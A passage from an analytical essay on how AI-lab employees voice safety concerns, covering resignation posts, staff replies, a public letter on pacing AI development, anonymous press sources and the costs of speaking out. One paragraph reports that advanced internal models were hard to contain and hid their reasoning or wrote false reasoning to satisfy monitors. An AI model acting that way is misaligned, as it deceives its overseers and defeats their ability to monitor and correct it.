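The first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to paddo, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Coxon had prepared by giving an interview to The Wall Street Journal, which published it 18 minutes before he posted. But paddo attributes the reach mainly to the replies, in which people still working at the companies said he was right.

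Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that extreme caution was needed, and two safety researchers there wrote in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down.

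Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, according to paddo. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace of AI development had come out a day earlier. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

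Hubinger's reply is the more informative of the two for employees, because he criticised his own employer's work under his own name before Amodei spoke. It is the clearest example among these five of a current employee doing so. But he had good reason to think it was safe. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had signed a public letter about the dangers of accelerating AI, and Anthropic has talked about catastrophic risk since its founding. Hubinger is also senior, and he defended the company's intentions alongside his criticism.

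The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had kept private because they see others revealing it. The speed of the replies fits this description, but at least some of the people who replied were already known for worrying about AI. Coxon's posts may have done more to increase the number of outsiders listening than to change what insiders dared to say.

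Coxon's case shows that an approaching vesting date doesn't always keep people quiet, and that a public critic of Anthropic could get a sympathetic answer from its chief executive. It can't show how often the vesting date does keep people quiet, because the public wouldn't know about any Anthropic employees who shared his view and decided to wait until November. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably left after their stock vested. They may have waited for the money, or the pattern may only reflect that most people who resign from any job have been there longer than six months.

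A better test would use many departures. If vesting dates delay criticism, former employees who criticise a company should have left unusually often in the weeks after an instalment vested, and more often than those who left without criticising it. Companies have the dates, and a researcher could collect some from former staff. Early critics like Coxon should also be more common where the cliff is shorter or absent, which researchers could check at OpenAI, since it removed its cliff.

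### A letter that chief executives signed

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter Amodei had signed, appeared in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down in case AI systems that do AI research improve faster than people can understand or control them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

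Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,171. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

An employee of either company who signed was therefore agreeing with the employer's stated position. The request also suited the companies in some ways, because it left the next step to the government and any resulting limits would presumably apply to rivals too. The signatories said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, an explanation that excuses every company for continuing.

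Some people went further in the personal comments published with the letter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" and wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow it down. But Gao blamed the fact that no one was willing to stop alone, and did not accuse OpenAI of doing anything its competitors were not doing.

### The sources who spoke to Axios

Four months later, people at the same companies anonymously made more specific complaints. On November 24, Mills reported in Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her article relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the two companies.

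They told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers had seen the most advanced ones hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

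| | *Pacing the Frontier* | Axios's sources |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,171 | More than two dozen |
| Identity | Published list of signatories | All unnamed |
| Main concern | The world has no way to slow AI development | Their own executives may put profit first |
| Inside information | None needed | Behaviour of unreleased models |
| Companies' response | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter | Both defended their precautions |

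OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back even when this was costly. As an example, it said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

The comparison is consistent with the idea that general calls for regulation are safer than criticism of one's own employer, but it doesn't prove it, because the two groups differed in several ways. The sources accused their own executives, but they also described confidential tests, which could justify dismissal even at a company that welcomes criticism. An employee might be willing to accuse the executives openly but still need anonymity to describe the tests.

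Hubinger's reply helps a little to separate these explanations. He criticised his own company's readiness by name, without revealing any particular test result, and his chief executive broadly agreed within days. This suggests that employees can criticise their employer specifically if its leaders share the view and no secrets are involved. The evidence lacks a case in which a current employee uses only public information to accuse named executives of a bad decision that those executives defend. If such employees kept their jobs and continued to be promoted, that would be much better evidence of tolerance than any number of signatures on a letter the chief executive agrees with.

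Anonymity also gives some idea of which risks matter most to sources. It makes dismissal or a poor review less likely, but it doesn't protect the value of a source's shares if the story lowers the share price. Mills's article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when staff could not yet sell most of their holdings. Some of her sources presumably held such shares and talked anyway, but anonymously, so they seem to have feared losing their jobs, harming their careers or being sued more than they feared a fall in the share price. These risks were in the same order in the worked example for the decision rule.

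General warnings may hardly affect the share price. Coxon's posts, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's agreement all came about ten weeks before Anthropic listed at roughly $1.4 trillion. Investors had evidently heard that the company's staff feared human extinction and bought the shares anyway. They might react differently to news that a particular product had failed a test and would be six months late.

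OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni less than two months before the Axios article. Even if the dismissals frightened their colleagues, people still talked to a journalist. The dismissals may have made people less willing to give their names, or discouraged them from talking to approved evaluators but not from talking in secret. That would be bad for OpenAI too, since it has more control over what an evaluator learns than over what a reporter learns.

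The sources' anonymity also makes their claims harder to assess. Unlike Mills, readers can't check how many of the sources work on safety, how many have seen the tests themselves, or whether some have a grudge or a stake in a rival. Mills left out details that might have identified someone, and an outside expert would often need those details to judge the claim.

### Safety in numbers

Each signatory is safer when many people sign, if the company can punish only a few. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss five signatories of a letter, chosen at random. If 13 of its employees signed, each faces a 38% chance of dismissal. If 394 signed, the number of OpenAI employees who reportedly signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the chance is 1.3%. For an employee who would lose $600,000, the expected cost of signing drops from about $231,000 to about $7,600.

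The company might not choose whom to punish at random, though. It could pick the organisers, or people whose managers already wanted them gone. It could also punish signatories in ways nobody would notice, such as a slightly worse review, which is as easy to give to 394 people as to five. Outsiders would need the companies' promotion records to know whether this has happened to anyone who signed one of these letters.

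A letter may also attract many signatories because it is already safe to sign, rather than becoming safe because many people sign it. People sign readily when a letter is mild and their chief executive has signed it, so the letters with the most signatories will tend to be those that took the least courage to sign. *Pacing the Frontier* had 90 times as many signatories as *A Right to Warn*, but it did not ask any company to give up its power to punish people who disclose its secrets.

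The 2023 letter shows that employees can come under pressure to sign once most of their team has, because refusing becomes conspicuous. That pressure helps a letter criticising management only if the letter gets past the first few signatures, when each signer is still exposed. Organisers could reduce that risk by collecting signatures in confidence and publishing none until, say, 100 people have signed. A trusted outsider, such as a law firm, could hold the list. This method would suit an objection to a company's general testing policy, which hundreds of employees can judge, but not an evaluator's objection to one test that only three colleagues have seen.
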